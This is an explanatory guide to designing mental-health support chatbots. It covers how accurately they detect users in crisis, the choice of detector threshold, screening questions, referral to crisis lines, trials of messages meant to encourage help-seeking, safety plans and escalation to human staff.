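Veiled crisis statements are hard to recognise even within one message. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI systems for people who care for relatives, found that four LLMs from that year recognised an average of 37% of direct crisis statements and 14% of veiled ones. Another LLM did the scoring and the figures are provisional, but the gap appeared in all four models.

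Users may hint at a crisis in private language. One user of Ash, a generative mental health chatbot, invented a code of shapes and colours to refer to self-harm and to show how close they were to acting on their thoughts. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Simulations* that Ash's separate safety classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the conversational model interpreted them correctly and gave the user crisis contacts.

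In an audit of 20,000 real conversations, done mostly by staff of Ash's maker, an LLM flagged 800 for possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The safety classifier had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians read the other 344 and confirmed that 80 contained real signs. In 77 of those 80, the conversational model had still provided crisis contacts. A rule-based bot has no such model as a backup, which is a good reason to keep crisis contacts visible at all times.

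### Abuse, violence and medical emergencies

A detector that looks only for suicide risk would miss abuse, as Woebot and Wysa did in the BBC's test. The Verily filter also covers abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, substance misuse and violence towards others. General-purpose filters are a poor substitute. On the same simulated messages, OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 42% of crises, and fewer than 10% of one type. Nelson and colleagues point out that the tool was designed around different categories, but a support bot that relies on it will still have those gaps.

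People being abused may describe the other person and say little about themselves, as in "he checks my phone and I'm scared to go home". The crisis check therefore needs a separate category for threats from other people and a question such as "Are you safe where you are right now?"

The risk of violence towards others is hard to judge because angry people exaggerate. When Areias and colleagues counted a conversation as dangerous if any psychologist saw a risk to others, 84% of the system's flags for this risk were correct. When they required a majority of the psychologists to agree, the figure fell to 55%. A bot that invites people to say they are angry will quite often receive messages like "I could kill my brother", so it should ask what the user means before treating the message as a threat.

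The Verily filter's list omits medical emergencies, which matter for an anxiety bot because panic and heart attacks can both cause a racing heart, a tight chest and shortness of breath. A program cannot tell the two apart from text. If a user reports chest pain, fainting, serious trouble breathing or sudden weakness on one side of the body, the bot should direct them to emergency services without trying to diagnose the cause, even if they have just said they are anxious. This also applies during a breathing exercise, when the bot could easily mistake such a message for feedback. A word list is a sensible first check for these symptoms because people tend to name them plainly.

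### How many flags are real

Even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms when crises are rare. Suppose a bot receives 100,000 messages, 1 in 1,000 signals a crisis, and the detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. On average, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 crisis messages and 1,998 of the other 99,900, so only about 1 in 22 flagged messages would signal a crisis.

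- 100 messages signal a crisis. The detector catches 95 and misses 5.
- 99,900 messages do not. The detector wrongly flags 2% of them, which is 1,998.
- The detector therefore raises 2,093 flags, and 95 of them, about 4.5%, are real.

This last percentage is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged messages that are real crises. With π for the proportion of messages that signal a crisis, *s* for sensitivity and *c* for specificity, the general formula is

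PPV = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − c))

If 1 message in 100 signals a crisis, the same detector will catch 950 of the 1,000 crises in 100,000 messages and raise 1,980 false alarms. About 32% of its flags will then be correct.

Actual rates of crisis vary widely between chatbots. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025) quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, only 2.3% of the example detector's flags would be correct. On Ash, a mental health chatbot, clinicians found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 of 600 randomly chosen conversations. The auditing LLM had flagged 11 of the 600, including all six, so 55% of its flags were correct.

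The PPV on one service is therefore a poor guide to the PPV on another. In the SafeUT data, where 15% of conversations were higher-risk, 60% of RoBERTa's flags were correct. If the same model kept its sensitivity and specificity on a service where only 1 conversation in 1,000 was higher-risk, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. For the Verily filter, Nelson and colleagues project a PPV of 72% when 2% of messages are crises. They use the specificity from the simulated messages, but with the results from the human-written ones, the same formula gives about 12%.

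### Where to set the threshold

A classifier usually gives each message a probability of being a crisis, and the developer chooses how high it must be to raise a flag. A lower threshold catches more crises and produces more false alarms. Here are three invented settings for one detector, again with 100 crises in 100,000 messages:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are real |
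|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 99.8% | 80 | 20 | 200 | 29% |
| Medium | 95% | 98% | 95 | 5 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Low | 99% | 90% | 99 | 1 | 9,990 | 1% |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 15 more crises but raises 1,798 more false alarms, or about 120 for each extra crisis. Lowering it from medium to low catches only 4 more crises, with 1,998 more false alarms for each one.

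Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the two errors cost. If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, the bot should flag a message with crisis probability *p* when

pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F/(M + F)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the bot should flag anything with a probability of crisis above about 0.1%. By that standard, the medium threshold in the table is better than the high one, because it adds only 120 false alarms for each additional crisis it catches. The low threshold is worse than the medium one, because it adds 1,998 for each additional crisis.

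F depends largely on how the bot responds to a flag. If a flag locks the conversation or sends police to someone's home, a false alarm can be frightening, and the person may never mention a dark thought to a bot again. If this harsh response makes a miss only 50 times as bad as a false alarm, even the medium threshold is too low, and the bot ends up missing 20 crises in 100. A gentle first response keeps F small and lets the detector be sensitive. The bot can acknowledge what the user wrote, ask one direct question, show crisis contacts and let the user continue. The contacts are essential because chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to help, as Nix (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*.

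False alarms are a problem even when the bot asks gently. If the detector has a specificity of 98%, a user who sends 20 harmless messages has a 33% chance of triggering at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98²⁰), assuming independent errors. Someone who gets the same question in every third conversation will soon answer it without reading. Once the user has answered clearly, the bot can stop repeating the question for similar vague hints in that session, but it must still react to any new or plainer statement.

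When flags go to human reviewers, the reviewers' time also limits how low the threshold can be. Ash's auditors ran their LLM four times on each conversation. At first, clinicians reviewed every conversation it flagged at least once, unless the safety classifier had already caught it. There were soon more false flags than the clinicians could review, so the team began requiring flags from at least three of the four runs. Stamatis and colleagues had some evidence that this was safe. Among 318 earlier conversations with only one or two flags, they had found none in which a user at risk had not received crisis contacts.

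### Asking the user directly

If a detector can't tell whether a user is suicidal, asking the user directly can settle it. Research does not support the common worry that asking about suicide might put the idea into someone's head. *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould et al., 2005) randomised 2,342 students at high schools in New York State to a survey with or without questions about suicide. Two days later, students who had answered the suicide questions were no more distressed than the others, and similar shares reported having had suicidal thoughts since the first survey (4.7% and 3.9%). The questions did not harm students with depression or a previous suicide attempt either.

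*Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi et al., 2014) reviewed 13 studies of adolescents and adults, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts after participants were asked about suicide. Fear of planting the idea is therefore a poor reason for a chatbot to avoid the subject, although these studies did not involve chatbots and an abrupt or badly timed question could still upset someone.

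The short form of the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which health services use widely, shows how to ask in steps. It covers:

- whether the person has wished to be dead;
- whether they have actually thought about killing themselves;
- if so, whether they have thought about how, whether they have had any intention of acting, and whether they have worked out a plan;
- whether they have ever done or prepared anything to end their life, and how recently.

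People who have not thought about killing themselves skip the middle group of questions but still get the last one. Fixed wording and simple branching suit a rule-based bot well. Morales Gil, Marti-Estevez and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*, found that rule-based chatbots deliver standard questionnaires with high reliability. This means that people's answers to related items agree with one another, but it does not show that the answers are honest.

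In the Sona study, a fixed questionnaire raised 234 alerts over the study period, while the conversation detector raised 50. Every participant answered the questionnaire, which had one item about feeling better off dead or hurting oneself, and 133 of 650 reported such thoughts in the previous two weeks. The comparison favours the questionnaire, since everyone had to answer it and its item includes fleeting thoughts. Glasner and colleagues had also recruited people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety for this phase.

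A "yes" to such a broad item rarely means an emergency. Clinicians completed 71 fuller assessments after alerts of both kinds. In 30, they found no recent suicidal thoughts or past attempts. In 40, they found recent suicidal thoughts or past attempts but no current suicidal thoughts, and in one they found current suicidal thoughts.

The question typically misses people who say "no" out of shame, distrust or fear of what will happen next, so a "no" should not override a plain statement the user has already made. The question still greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose the bot asks it after each of the 2,093 flags in the earlier example, and 90% of the users in crisis and 2% of the others say "yes". That leaves about 86 real crises and 40 false alarms, so 68% of the "yes" answers are real, compared with 4.5% of the flags. The nine or ten users who are in crisis but deny it should still see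 the crisis contacts.

### Why nobody can predict who will attempt suicide

A chatbot can recognise when someone says they are in danger, although current detectors miss hints and coded language. Predicting who will attempt suicide is much harder. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Franklin and colleagues which found that traditional risk factors predict suicidal behaviour only slightly better than chance. In its 2022 guideline *Self-harm*, Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who should be offered treatment. The Columbia questions are therefore a good way to find out what a person is thinking and planning today, but a bot should not use the answers to predict whether that person will attempt suicide.

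Chatbots also struggle to tell intermediate levels of risk apart. Elbarbary and colleagues describe a test in which three chatbots produced 9,000 answers to 30 questions about suicide that experts had sorted by risk. All three declined the most dangerous questions, and two always answered the safest, but they did not meaningfully distinguish between low, medium and high risk. In another study in the review, chatbots rated the most acute cases among veterans too low and the least acute too high. *MHDash* (2026), a platform for testing mental health assistants, found that moderately severe cases were harder to recognise than extreme ones and accounted for most of the misses.

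A model can have these failures and still score well overall. Morales Gil and colleagues report correlations as high as 0.96 between LLMs' and expert clinicians' assessments of suicide risk, but a model can achieve a high correlation by getting the obvious cases right. People whose risk is less obvious may need help just as much, and many of them will not describe their danger in extreme terms.

Two risk levels are therefore enough for a support bot, which has little to gain from sorting users into low, medium and high risk. At any sign of danger, the bot should ask the direct question and give crisis contacts. If the threat is immediate, such as an attempt in progress, a violent person nearby or symptoms of a medical emergency, it should direct the user to emergency services without asking further questions. If the bot is unsure which level applies, it can ask whether the user is in danger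 right now, with the emergency number already on the screen.

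## Referring users to crisis lines and to ordinary care

After a flag, the bot has only a few lines of text to get the user to a person who can help, and most people who see a crisis number on a screen do not use it. Developers therefore need to think about the wording, which service to suggest and how many steps the user must take to reach it.

### What to say after a flag

The reply can be as short as this: "Thank you for telling me. That sounds very hard. Are you safe right now? I'm a program and can't call anyone for you, but a trained counsellor can talk or text with you." Buttons below it let the user text a counsellor, call one, call the emergency number, or tell the bot it has misunderstood.

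The bot thanks the user first because they may not have told anyone else. It does not claim to understand. It asks about safety to identify people who need the emergency number, but it shows the contacts whether or not the user answers. It also says that it is a program, because a user who believes someone is reading may wait for help that isn't coming. If staff do read the messages, the bot should say so and say when they read them.

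On a phone, each button should open the dialler or a text message with the number already filled in. The bot should also tell the user what will happen next. A call to 988, the US crisis line, starts with a recorded greeting. Enough callers hang up early that the government tested a shorter, warmer version in 2023, as the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Decreasing abandonment of calls to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline* describes. A user who expects a recording is less likely to feel dismissed by it.

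Koko, an online peer-support service, shows how to ask follow-up questions without delaying help. According to *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019), its bot first asked flagged users what was troubling them most. If they named a serious concern, such as suicide or self-injury, the bot asked about current thoughts, plans and past attempts. As soon as one answer indicated high risk, it stopped asking questions and showed the crisis contacts.

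About one in six flagged users said their post was about somebody else. A bot needs a reply for them too, because crisis lines also advise people worried about a friend. A phone call may be dangerous for a user whose abuser is in the next room, so the bot should ask whether it is safe to talk, offer a text or chat service, and provide a button that quickly hides the conversation.

### Finding a service where the user is

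The crisis number 988 works in the United States and Canada but not in Britain. A bot that stores no location has to ask which country the user is in before it can show the right number. Asking after a message is flagged adds a step when the user may be in crisis. It is better to ask at the start of the first conversation, explain why, and store only the country.

The phone's region setting is a useful fallback for guessing the user's country, provided the bot shows its guess and lets the user change it. Language is a poor guide because people in dozens of countries write in English or Spanish. If the user won't name a country, the bot can link to an international directory of helplines, such as Find A Helpline.

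The list also needs regular checks because services close. In 2017, Koko sent Americans with eating disorders to the National Eating Disorders Association, which closed its helpline in 2023. The government ended 988's separate "press 3" option for LGBTQ+ young people in July 2025, according to AJMC (2026).

Referring every user to the emergency number as a precaution can cause harm in the United States. *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises* notes that calls to 911 about mental health often bring the police, and that arrests, injuries and shootings can follow. The bot should show the emergency number at all times but recommend it only when someone is in immediate danger.

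### Why a number alone goes unused

About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on the website of 113, the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) report in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* that around 70% score in the severe range, yet fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. Even on the helpline's own website, most people who learned that their suicidal thoughts were severe did not look up how to contact it.

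Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (*Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 2025) surveyed 53 US adults who had turned to AI during a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline. A third had avoided people because they feared judgement, and about as many had no professional or friend available at the time. Others did not want to be a burden. One person used ChatGPT because it "took the least amount of effort."

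The survey recruited people who already used AI, so it cannot show how common these views are. But it suggests that many users have a reason for ignoring the crisis line number, and that repeating it in larger type will not help. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed 16 mental health experts, who saw contact with other people as essential in a crisis. The paper concludes that AI should prepare users for that contact instead of replacing it.

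### Trials of answering users' worries

A barrier reduction intervention is a short automated exchange that asks what keeps a person from using a crisis service and responds to that concern. It suits a rule-based bot because common concerns can be listed in a menu and experts can write the responses in advance.

#### The Koko trial

Koko randomly assigned 39,450 new users to two versions of its service in August and September 2017. Classifiers, helped by human moderators in doubtful cases, flagged possible crises in posts by 1,580 of these users, 775 in the treatment group and 805 in the control group. Koko showed crisis contacts to all the flagged users, and those in the control group then carried on using the service.

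In the treatment group, the bot also asked how likely users were to try the contacts. Anyone who answered "very likely" could continue at once. The others saw a menu of five worries and could tap any of them for a two- or three-sentence reply. For example, someone who was afraid of the police could learn that crisis lines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

At least five hours later, the bot asked whether users had tried any of the contacts. In the treatment group, 48.9% of those who answered said yes, compared with 39.8% in the control group, a relative increase of 23% (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%). About 11 users would have to go through the exchange for one more to report using a service.

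Only 652 people, or 41%, answered. Counting everyone who did not answer as not having used a service lowers the figures to 20.5% and 16.1% and raises the 11 to 23. People at high risk were slightly less likely to answer, though that difference may be due to chance.

The larger problem is that the result relies on self-report. A "yes" to "Did you try any of the resources I sent you?" could mean a long talk with a counsellor or a tap on a link. Of the users who had told the bot they were not in crisis and later answered the follow-up, 41% said they had used the services. Jaroszewski and colleagues suspect that some of these users had denied a real crisis. Some may also have barely looked at the services they reported using.

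The bot never asked the control group the question about likelihood, so the trial cannot separate the effect of that question from the effect of the replies. Among reluctant users, who saw the menu, 43.3% reported using a service. If the control group had the same share of willing users, and those users reported using services at the same rate, then about 32% of its reluctant users reported using one. This gives a rough estimate of 11 or 12 percentage points for the benefit to people who saw the menu. The result also calls for caution because Morris co-founded Koko.

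#### The Dutch trial

Van der Burgt and colleagues ran a stricter test on the 113 website in late 2022. They randomised 1,222 people who had severe suicidal thoughts and had not said they were very likely to contact the helpline. Each person chose a reason for hesitating to contact it. The 612 people in the control group then read the site's usual advice, while the other 610 read a text addressing their reason, with quotations from a person who had sought help and from two counsellors. Both groups then had to choose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

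Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the tailored group pressed "helpline", compared with 35.7% of the control group. The odds ratio was 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 1.18), so the tailored text had no detectable effect on use of the link. Results were similar for men (33% and 35%). People aged 40 to 70 seemed to respond slightly better to the tailored text (32% and 27%), but there were only 172 of them, and chance could easily explain the difference.

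The tailored group did say they were more likely to contact the helpline later. Their average rose from 2.41 to 2.78 on a five-point scale, while the control group's rose from 2.40 to 2.55. The helpline is anonymous, so nobody knows whether they contacted it. More than a third of participants dropped out, 241 from the tailored group and 209 from the control group.

About a third of these reluctant people pressed the button in both groups, whereas fewer than a tenth of ordinary test-takers open the contact page. This may be the trial's most useful result, but the comparison is loose because the trial was not designed to make it and people who volunteer for a study may be more willing to seek help. Still, asking people what holds them back and then making them choose between "helpline" and "exit" may have led more of them to press the button than the carefully written text did. A bot can easily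 copy that screen.

#### ResourceBot

Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, adapted the Koko exchange for repeated use. Over two weeks, 74 US adults with recent suicidal thoughts answered up to six short surveys a day on their phones. When participants rated their suicidal intent above 1 out of 10, the app sent them ResourceBot, at most once a day. The app sent it 221 times, to 36 people.

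People opened and submitted it 87% of the time, but in the follow-ups an hour later nobody reported using a crisis service. Their most common reasons were that they did not think it would help (46% of follow-ups) and that they had handled things on their own (42%).

The 87% also overstates how far people got. Before showing any contacts, ResourceBot asked users to confirm that they were having a hard time, and then whether they preferred to call or text. Many skipped these questions, so only 100 of the 221 deployments reached the contacts. In those 100, people chose text services 81 times and phone lines 19 times. A bot should show the contacts first and make texting at least as prominent as calling.

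There was no control group, and because the threshold was low, many of these moments were probably not emergencies. Most participants had never called a crisis line, and the 25 who had called one rated it 1.1 out of 5 for helpfulness on average. A chatbot's wording cannot make up for a bad experience with a crisis line. MDedge's *Young adults suicidal ideation* reports a 2026 study that concluded crisis text services could benefit from "improved conversational quality".

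#### A one-minute version on social media

In a later Koko trial, Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023, *Improving uptake of mental health crisis resources*) randomised users whom social media platforms had flagged as possibly in crisis. One group received the 988 number and the other a one-minute programme meant to increase hope and encourage help-seeking. In the programme group, 78% reported using the resources they had received, against 39% of the group that got the number. Hopelessness also fell more in the programme group over the next ten minutes, by about a third of a standard deviation.

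These outcomes are also self-reported, and "using resources" doesn't necessarily mean speaking to a counsellor. Ten minutes is too short to tell whether the hope lasted. Morris of Koko was again a co-author.

The two trials with clear gains relied on participants' reports of what they had done, while the Dutch trial, which recorded clicks, found no gain. The gains may still be real, since the Dutch trial could not detect anyone who made contact an hour later. A trial could settle the question by recording, with users' consent, whether a call or chat connected.

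Until then, a menu of worries is worth adding underneath the contacts, as long as it stays short. Kaveladze (2025), in *Longer single session interventions may not be better*, notes that people are less likely to drop out of shorter programmes. The replies could start from the worries in these trials:

| Worry | How common | What the bot can reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I just want to chat" | 53% of reluctant Koko users | Some services work by text or web chat |
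| "Don't want police called" | 43% of reluctant Koko users | How rarely the line sends anyone, without a promise that it never will |
| "Thoughts too intense" | 31% of reluctant Koko users | Counsellors are trained to hear thoughts like these |
| "I don't think that my problems are serious enough" | 27% of people who finished the Dutch trial | Nobody has to reach a certain level of distress first |
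| "Didn't think it would help" | 46% of ResourceBot follow-ups | A different kind of service from the one that disappointed them |

Koko left out one common reason, that users felt they were not in danger and could manage alone. The bot could not tell whether they were right, and contradicting them might have put them off. A bot can suggest saving the number for later without disputing that belief.

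### What crisis lines do for people who use them

Referring a user to a crisis line helps only if the line helps its callers. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) followed 1,085 suicidal callers to US crisis centres. Callers felt less suicidal by the end of the call, and the 380 whom the researchers reached again had become less hopeless in the following weeks. The study had no control group, because leaving callers unanswered would be unethical, and some callers would have felt better anyway.

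Evidence about deaths comes from comparing whole populations. The United States replaced its ten-digit crisis number with 988 in July 2022, and the line has since had more than 23 million contacts, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026). In a study published in JAMA in April 2026, researchers used earlier death certificates to project how many people aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide without the change. By the end of 2024, 35,529 had died, 11% fewer than the projected 39,901, according to HealthDay's *Launch of 988 Lifeline Tied to Drop in Suicides in Teens*.

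OrthoAtlanta's *988 Hotline Leads to Fewer Suicides Among Young People, Study Finds* reports two comparisons that support the idea that 988 contributed to the drop in suicides among young people. Suicides among people over 65, who use the line less, fell only about 4.5% below the projection. England, where the national crisis line did not change, had no similar drop among young people.

The comparison between US states is less clear. In the ten states where answered calls rose most, deaths among young people were 18.2% below the projection. In the ten where they rose least, deaths were still 10.6% below it, although calls there had grown by only about a quarter. Much of the fall may therefore have had other causes. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Launch of 988 hotline linked with drop in suicide deaths among teens* (2026) notes that the researchers cannot say 988 was the sole cause.

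This evidence is enough to justify referring users to a crisis line, but it does not show that a chatbot's referral saves lives, because none of the referral trials measured suicide attempts or deaths.

### Stopping the conversation or continuing it

Some developers make the chatbot stop its normal replies when it flags a message. CARES-MDD, a generative chatbot for people with depression in Hong Kong, looks for expressions such as "suicidal" or "giving up". When it finds one, it suspends the conversation and shows a fixed page of hotlines that users can dial directly. In *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, Lo, Yu and colleagues (2026) had ten people with depression and eight clinicians try it.

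The clinicians considered the safety gate non-negotiable because the developers have a duty of care. Stopping the chat prevents the model from generating something harmful at the most dangerous moment, and it removes a reason to stay in the chat instead of calling for help. But some testers with depression found the interruption abrupt, and a common Cantonese exclamation meaning roughly "oh no" could trigger the gate because it contains the word for dying. People who were only venting suddenly saw a page of emergency numbers. The clinicians also disliked that the gate was all-or-nothing, since a human therapist would adjust the response to the person.

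Jacobson told Hepburn that Therabot's developers trained the model to support people in a crisis, partly because some users may accept no other help. When its classifiers detect a risk, the chat stays open and a red button flashes in the app, directing the user to 911, 988 or a crisis text line. During Therabot's trial, the team also watched every message in near real time, so the trial provides little evidence of how safe this policy would be without supervision.

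No trial has randomly assigned people in crisis to a bot that stops the conversation or one that continues it. The best indirect evidence comes from the Koko trial, where the most common worry was "I just want to chat". Users who feel that way will probably feel rejected by a locked screen, and may close the app without calling anyone. Ajmani and colleagues surveyed people who had talked to an AI in a crisis, and 79% were satisfied with the conversation. However, only four respondents described being actively suicidal at the time, and a survey cannot include anyone who died.

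The choice is less stark for a rule-based bot, because it generates no new sentences and so cannot produce dangerous advice by continuing. But it would be wrong to return to the exercise as if nothing had happened. A sensible policy is to stop the exercise, keep the text box open and fix the contacts at the top of the screen. The bot can then ask a few approved questions, such as whether anyone is with the user and whether they would like to text a counsellor together with a friend.

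A hybrid chatbot can switch off its LLM and use the same approved questions. Lo and colleagues have similarly revised their design to show the hotlines alongside the dialogue instead of ending the conversation.

### Users who are unwell but not in crisis

Many users are in no danger but need more than a breathing exercise. The bot should suggest a doctor or therapist if low mood or worry has been present on most days for two weeks, if it interferes with work, sleep or eating, or if the user keeps returning with the same problem and the exercises do not help. A doctor is the better first contact when the user has physical symptoms, such as exhaustion or a racing heart, that may have another cause.

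A short questionnaire can make this decision more consistent. The PHQ-9 covers nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks and is scored from 0 to 27. Lo and colleagues treated a score of 10 or more as a sign of elevated symptoms, not a diagnosis. A bot could recommend an appointment at that score. It must also check the ninth item, about thoughts of death or self-harm, separately, because a user could score only 3 in total, all from that item, and need the crisis questions immediately.

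Referrals should avoid mental-health labels where possible. *Mental Distress, Label Avoidance, and Use of a Mental Health Chatbot*, a US survey, found that distressed people who wanted to avoid being seen as mentally ill were more likely to use a chatbot. Telling these users that they may have an anxiety disorder gives them the label they wanted to avoid. The bot could suggest care more gently by saying, "A doctor can help with worry and poor sleep like this." Some users need a different kind of help. The user in Alazraki's example who could not pay the rent should be referred to a housing or debt adviser.

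#### A chatbot that makes the referral itself

In England, adults can refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies, a free service for anxiety and depression. Some local services have a chatbot called Limbic Access on their websites. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* describes how the chatbot collects contact details, checks whether the person is eligible, and asks standard questions about symptoms, including the PHQ-9. It attaches the answers to the referral, so the patient does not have to find the right form or make a phone call. If someone reports a high acute risk, such as suicidal intent, the chatbot directs them to emergency services and alerts the Talking Therapies service.

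Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, studied 129,400 patients at 28 services, half of which had adopted a chatbot. Referrals rose by 15% at the services with the chatbot and by 6% at matched services without it. If referrals at the chatbot services would otherwise also have risen by 6%, the chatbot brought in about 8% more referrals than those services would have had without it.

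Referrals rose more among some minorities. In the version later published in Nature Medicine, they rose by 179% for non-binary people and 29% for ethnic minorities, according to The Loh Down on Science's *Bot Therapy*. The non-binary group was small, so it took fewer extra referrals to produce a large percentage increase. Patients often commented that they valued having no human involved, which fits the fear of judgement that Ajmani and colleagues found.

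The services had not adopted the chatbot at random, and those that adopted it may also have been working harder to attract patients in other ways. All the researchers worked for Limbic or were paid by it. More referrals are also not the same as more recovery, as Jacqueline Sin, a professor of mental health nursing, points out in a commentary summarised in Wigmore's *City academic authors Nature Medicine article*. *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care* reports that patients who used Limbic Access waited less, dropped out less and recovered more often than those assessed in the usual way, but that comparison was also observational.

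A support bot may not produce the same increase because, unlike its users, people who use Limbic Access have already come to a therapy service's website. But the bot can remove some of the same obstacles by linking straight to the local self-referral form and, if the user agrees, writing a short summary of their answers to paste into it.

### Helping to write a safety plan

A safety plan is a short written list that a person makes in advance and follows when suicidal thoughts return. It usually covers:

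- warning signs that a crisis is building;
- things the person can do alone to take their mind off it;
- people and places that offer distraction;
- friends or relatives they can ask for help;
- professionals and crisis services they can contact;
- ways to make their surroundings safer.

This suits a scripted bot unusually well, because the bot can ask one fixed question for each part and save the answer in the user's own words without interpreting it. The bot can fill in the crisis services, since it already has the contacts for the user's country. The crisis check must still run on every answer. For the last part, the bot should only ask who could help make the home safer, and leave the details to a counsellor or someone the user trusts.

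Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) studied patients who had come to emergency departments at US veterans' hospitals with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Over six months, 3.0% of those who made a safety plan with staff and received follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care. The study was not randomised, and the calls may have contributed as much as the plan. A bot that offers only the questionnaire may not provide the same benefit.

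There is less evidence for plans that people write in a chat. *Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning* tested a chat-based version of a similar plan with adolescents who had recent suicidal thoughts. The trial had 51 participants in three groups, far too few to show whether such plans prevent suicide attempts.

The bot should offer the plan only when the user is not in immediate danger, and never as a condition for seeing the crisis contacts. It also has to let users keep what they write. The 2021 SAT bot deletes all text at the end of a session, so it would delete the plan when the user might need it. Saving a copy on the phone solves this for most people, but the bot should first ask whether anyone else can read the phone. ScienceAlert's *The 988 Hotline Is Saving Thousands of Lives, US Study Suggests* reports that 988 counsellors also help callers make safety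 plans, so users who go on to call can use their draft on the call.

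## Bringing in a human

After a referral, the user still has to press a button and start talking to a stranger. Escalation brings a human into the case, and in most forms someone other than the user makes the first contact. That requires staff, or at least a willing friend, and it raises the question of what to do when the user does not want anyone told.

### Four forms of escalation

| Form | Who acts | How fast | What that person sees | If nobody answers |
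|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live transfer | A crisis counsellor | Minutes, if one is free | What the user tells them, plus any summary the user agrees to send | The user waits in a queue or gives up |
| Alert to the service's own clinicians | Whoever is on duty | Minutes to hours | The flagged message and often the user's record | The alert sits unread unless it passes to a second person |
| Message to a contact the user named | A friend or relative | Whenever they read it | A short notice, usually without the conversation | The user is no better off than before |
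| Call to emergency services | Police or an ambulance crew | Depends on the area | What the caller reports | The caller must keep trying, and a crew still needs an address |

In a live transfer, the bot keeps the user connected until a counsellor replies. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would like AI companies to work with services such as 988 on something similar. She told NPR that this might mean "having a human jump into the conversation at some point".

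Crisis services can lack the capacity to respond to everyone who contacts them. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2020 the forerunner of 988 could respond to only about 30% of chats and 56% of texts. Sorting the queue by urgency helps those at highest risk. When Crisis Text Line, a US text service, began using a model to do this, the median wait for high-risk texters fell from eight minutes to three.

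A bot that offers a transfer should keep the chat open while the user waits and suggest a second helpline after a few minutes. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* similarly advises trying another channel or helpline, and perhaps writing a safety plan in the meantime.

If a clinician has not opened an alert within, say, ten minutes, the program should send it to a second clinician. If the second doesn't open it in time either, the bot should tell the user that nobody has opened the alert yet and put the crisis line back at the top of the screen.

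No program should call emergency services by itself. About 1 in 22 flags was real in the detection section's example, so automatic calls would send crews to about 21 people who were not in crisis for each one who was. Most support bots also could not make a useful call, because they know only the user's first name and perhaps their country.

### The Cerebral system

The best-documented alert system comes from Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online. Its patients can message their care team in a chat. Most messages are about things like appointments and medication, but some come from patients in a crisis. Replies used to take more than nine hours on average.

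Swaminathan and colleagues built a program with two stages. The first filters out every message that contains none of 275 words and phrases that often occur in crisis messages, including mild ones such as "feel terrible". The second, a logistic regression, estimates the probability of a crisis from the words and short phrases in each remaining message. "Crisis" covers possible suicidal thoughts, thoughts of killing someone else, domestic violence and self-harm. Ambiguous messages such as "I need help" also count.

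To set the threshold, the team asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis. The group settled on 20. For a well-calibrated model, the formula F/(M + F) from the section on detection then gives a threshold of 1/21, or about 5%. The program used 1% instead, which produces more false alarms and fewer misses.

A script runs the program every ten minutes on the latest messages. It posts whatever it flags to Slack, a workplace messaging service, with the patient's words, the time and a link to the medical record. Crisis specialists read each post and press a button to mark the flag as appropriate or inappropriate. Staff handle all other messages as usual and must pass on any crisis they find.

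In October 2022, 32,803 patients sent 102,471 messages, about 0.5% of which were crises. The word list passed 9,795 messages to the second stage. The reported sensitivity was 97.5%, and 66% of the flags were correct. That works out to roughly 800 flags in the month, or 26 a day. The reported specificity of 97.0% seems to apply only to messages that passed the word list. About 99.7% of all harmless messages went unflagged, which is why two thirds of the flags could be correct even though crises were so rare.

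The number of missed crises is less certain. One table in the paper lists 28 crises that the word list missed, which would limit sensitivity to 95%. The error analysis counts only 17 misses in total, including four where the word list lacked phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". Any crisis that neither the program nor the staff noticed would count as a harmless message.

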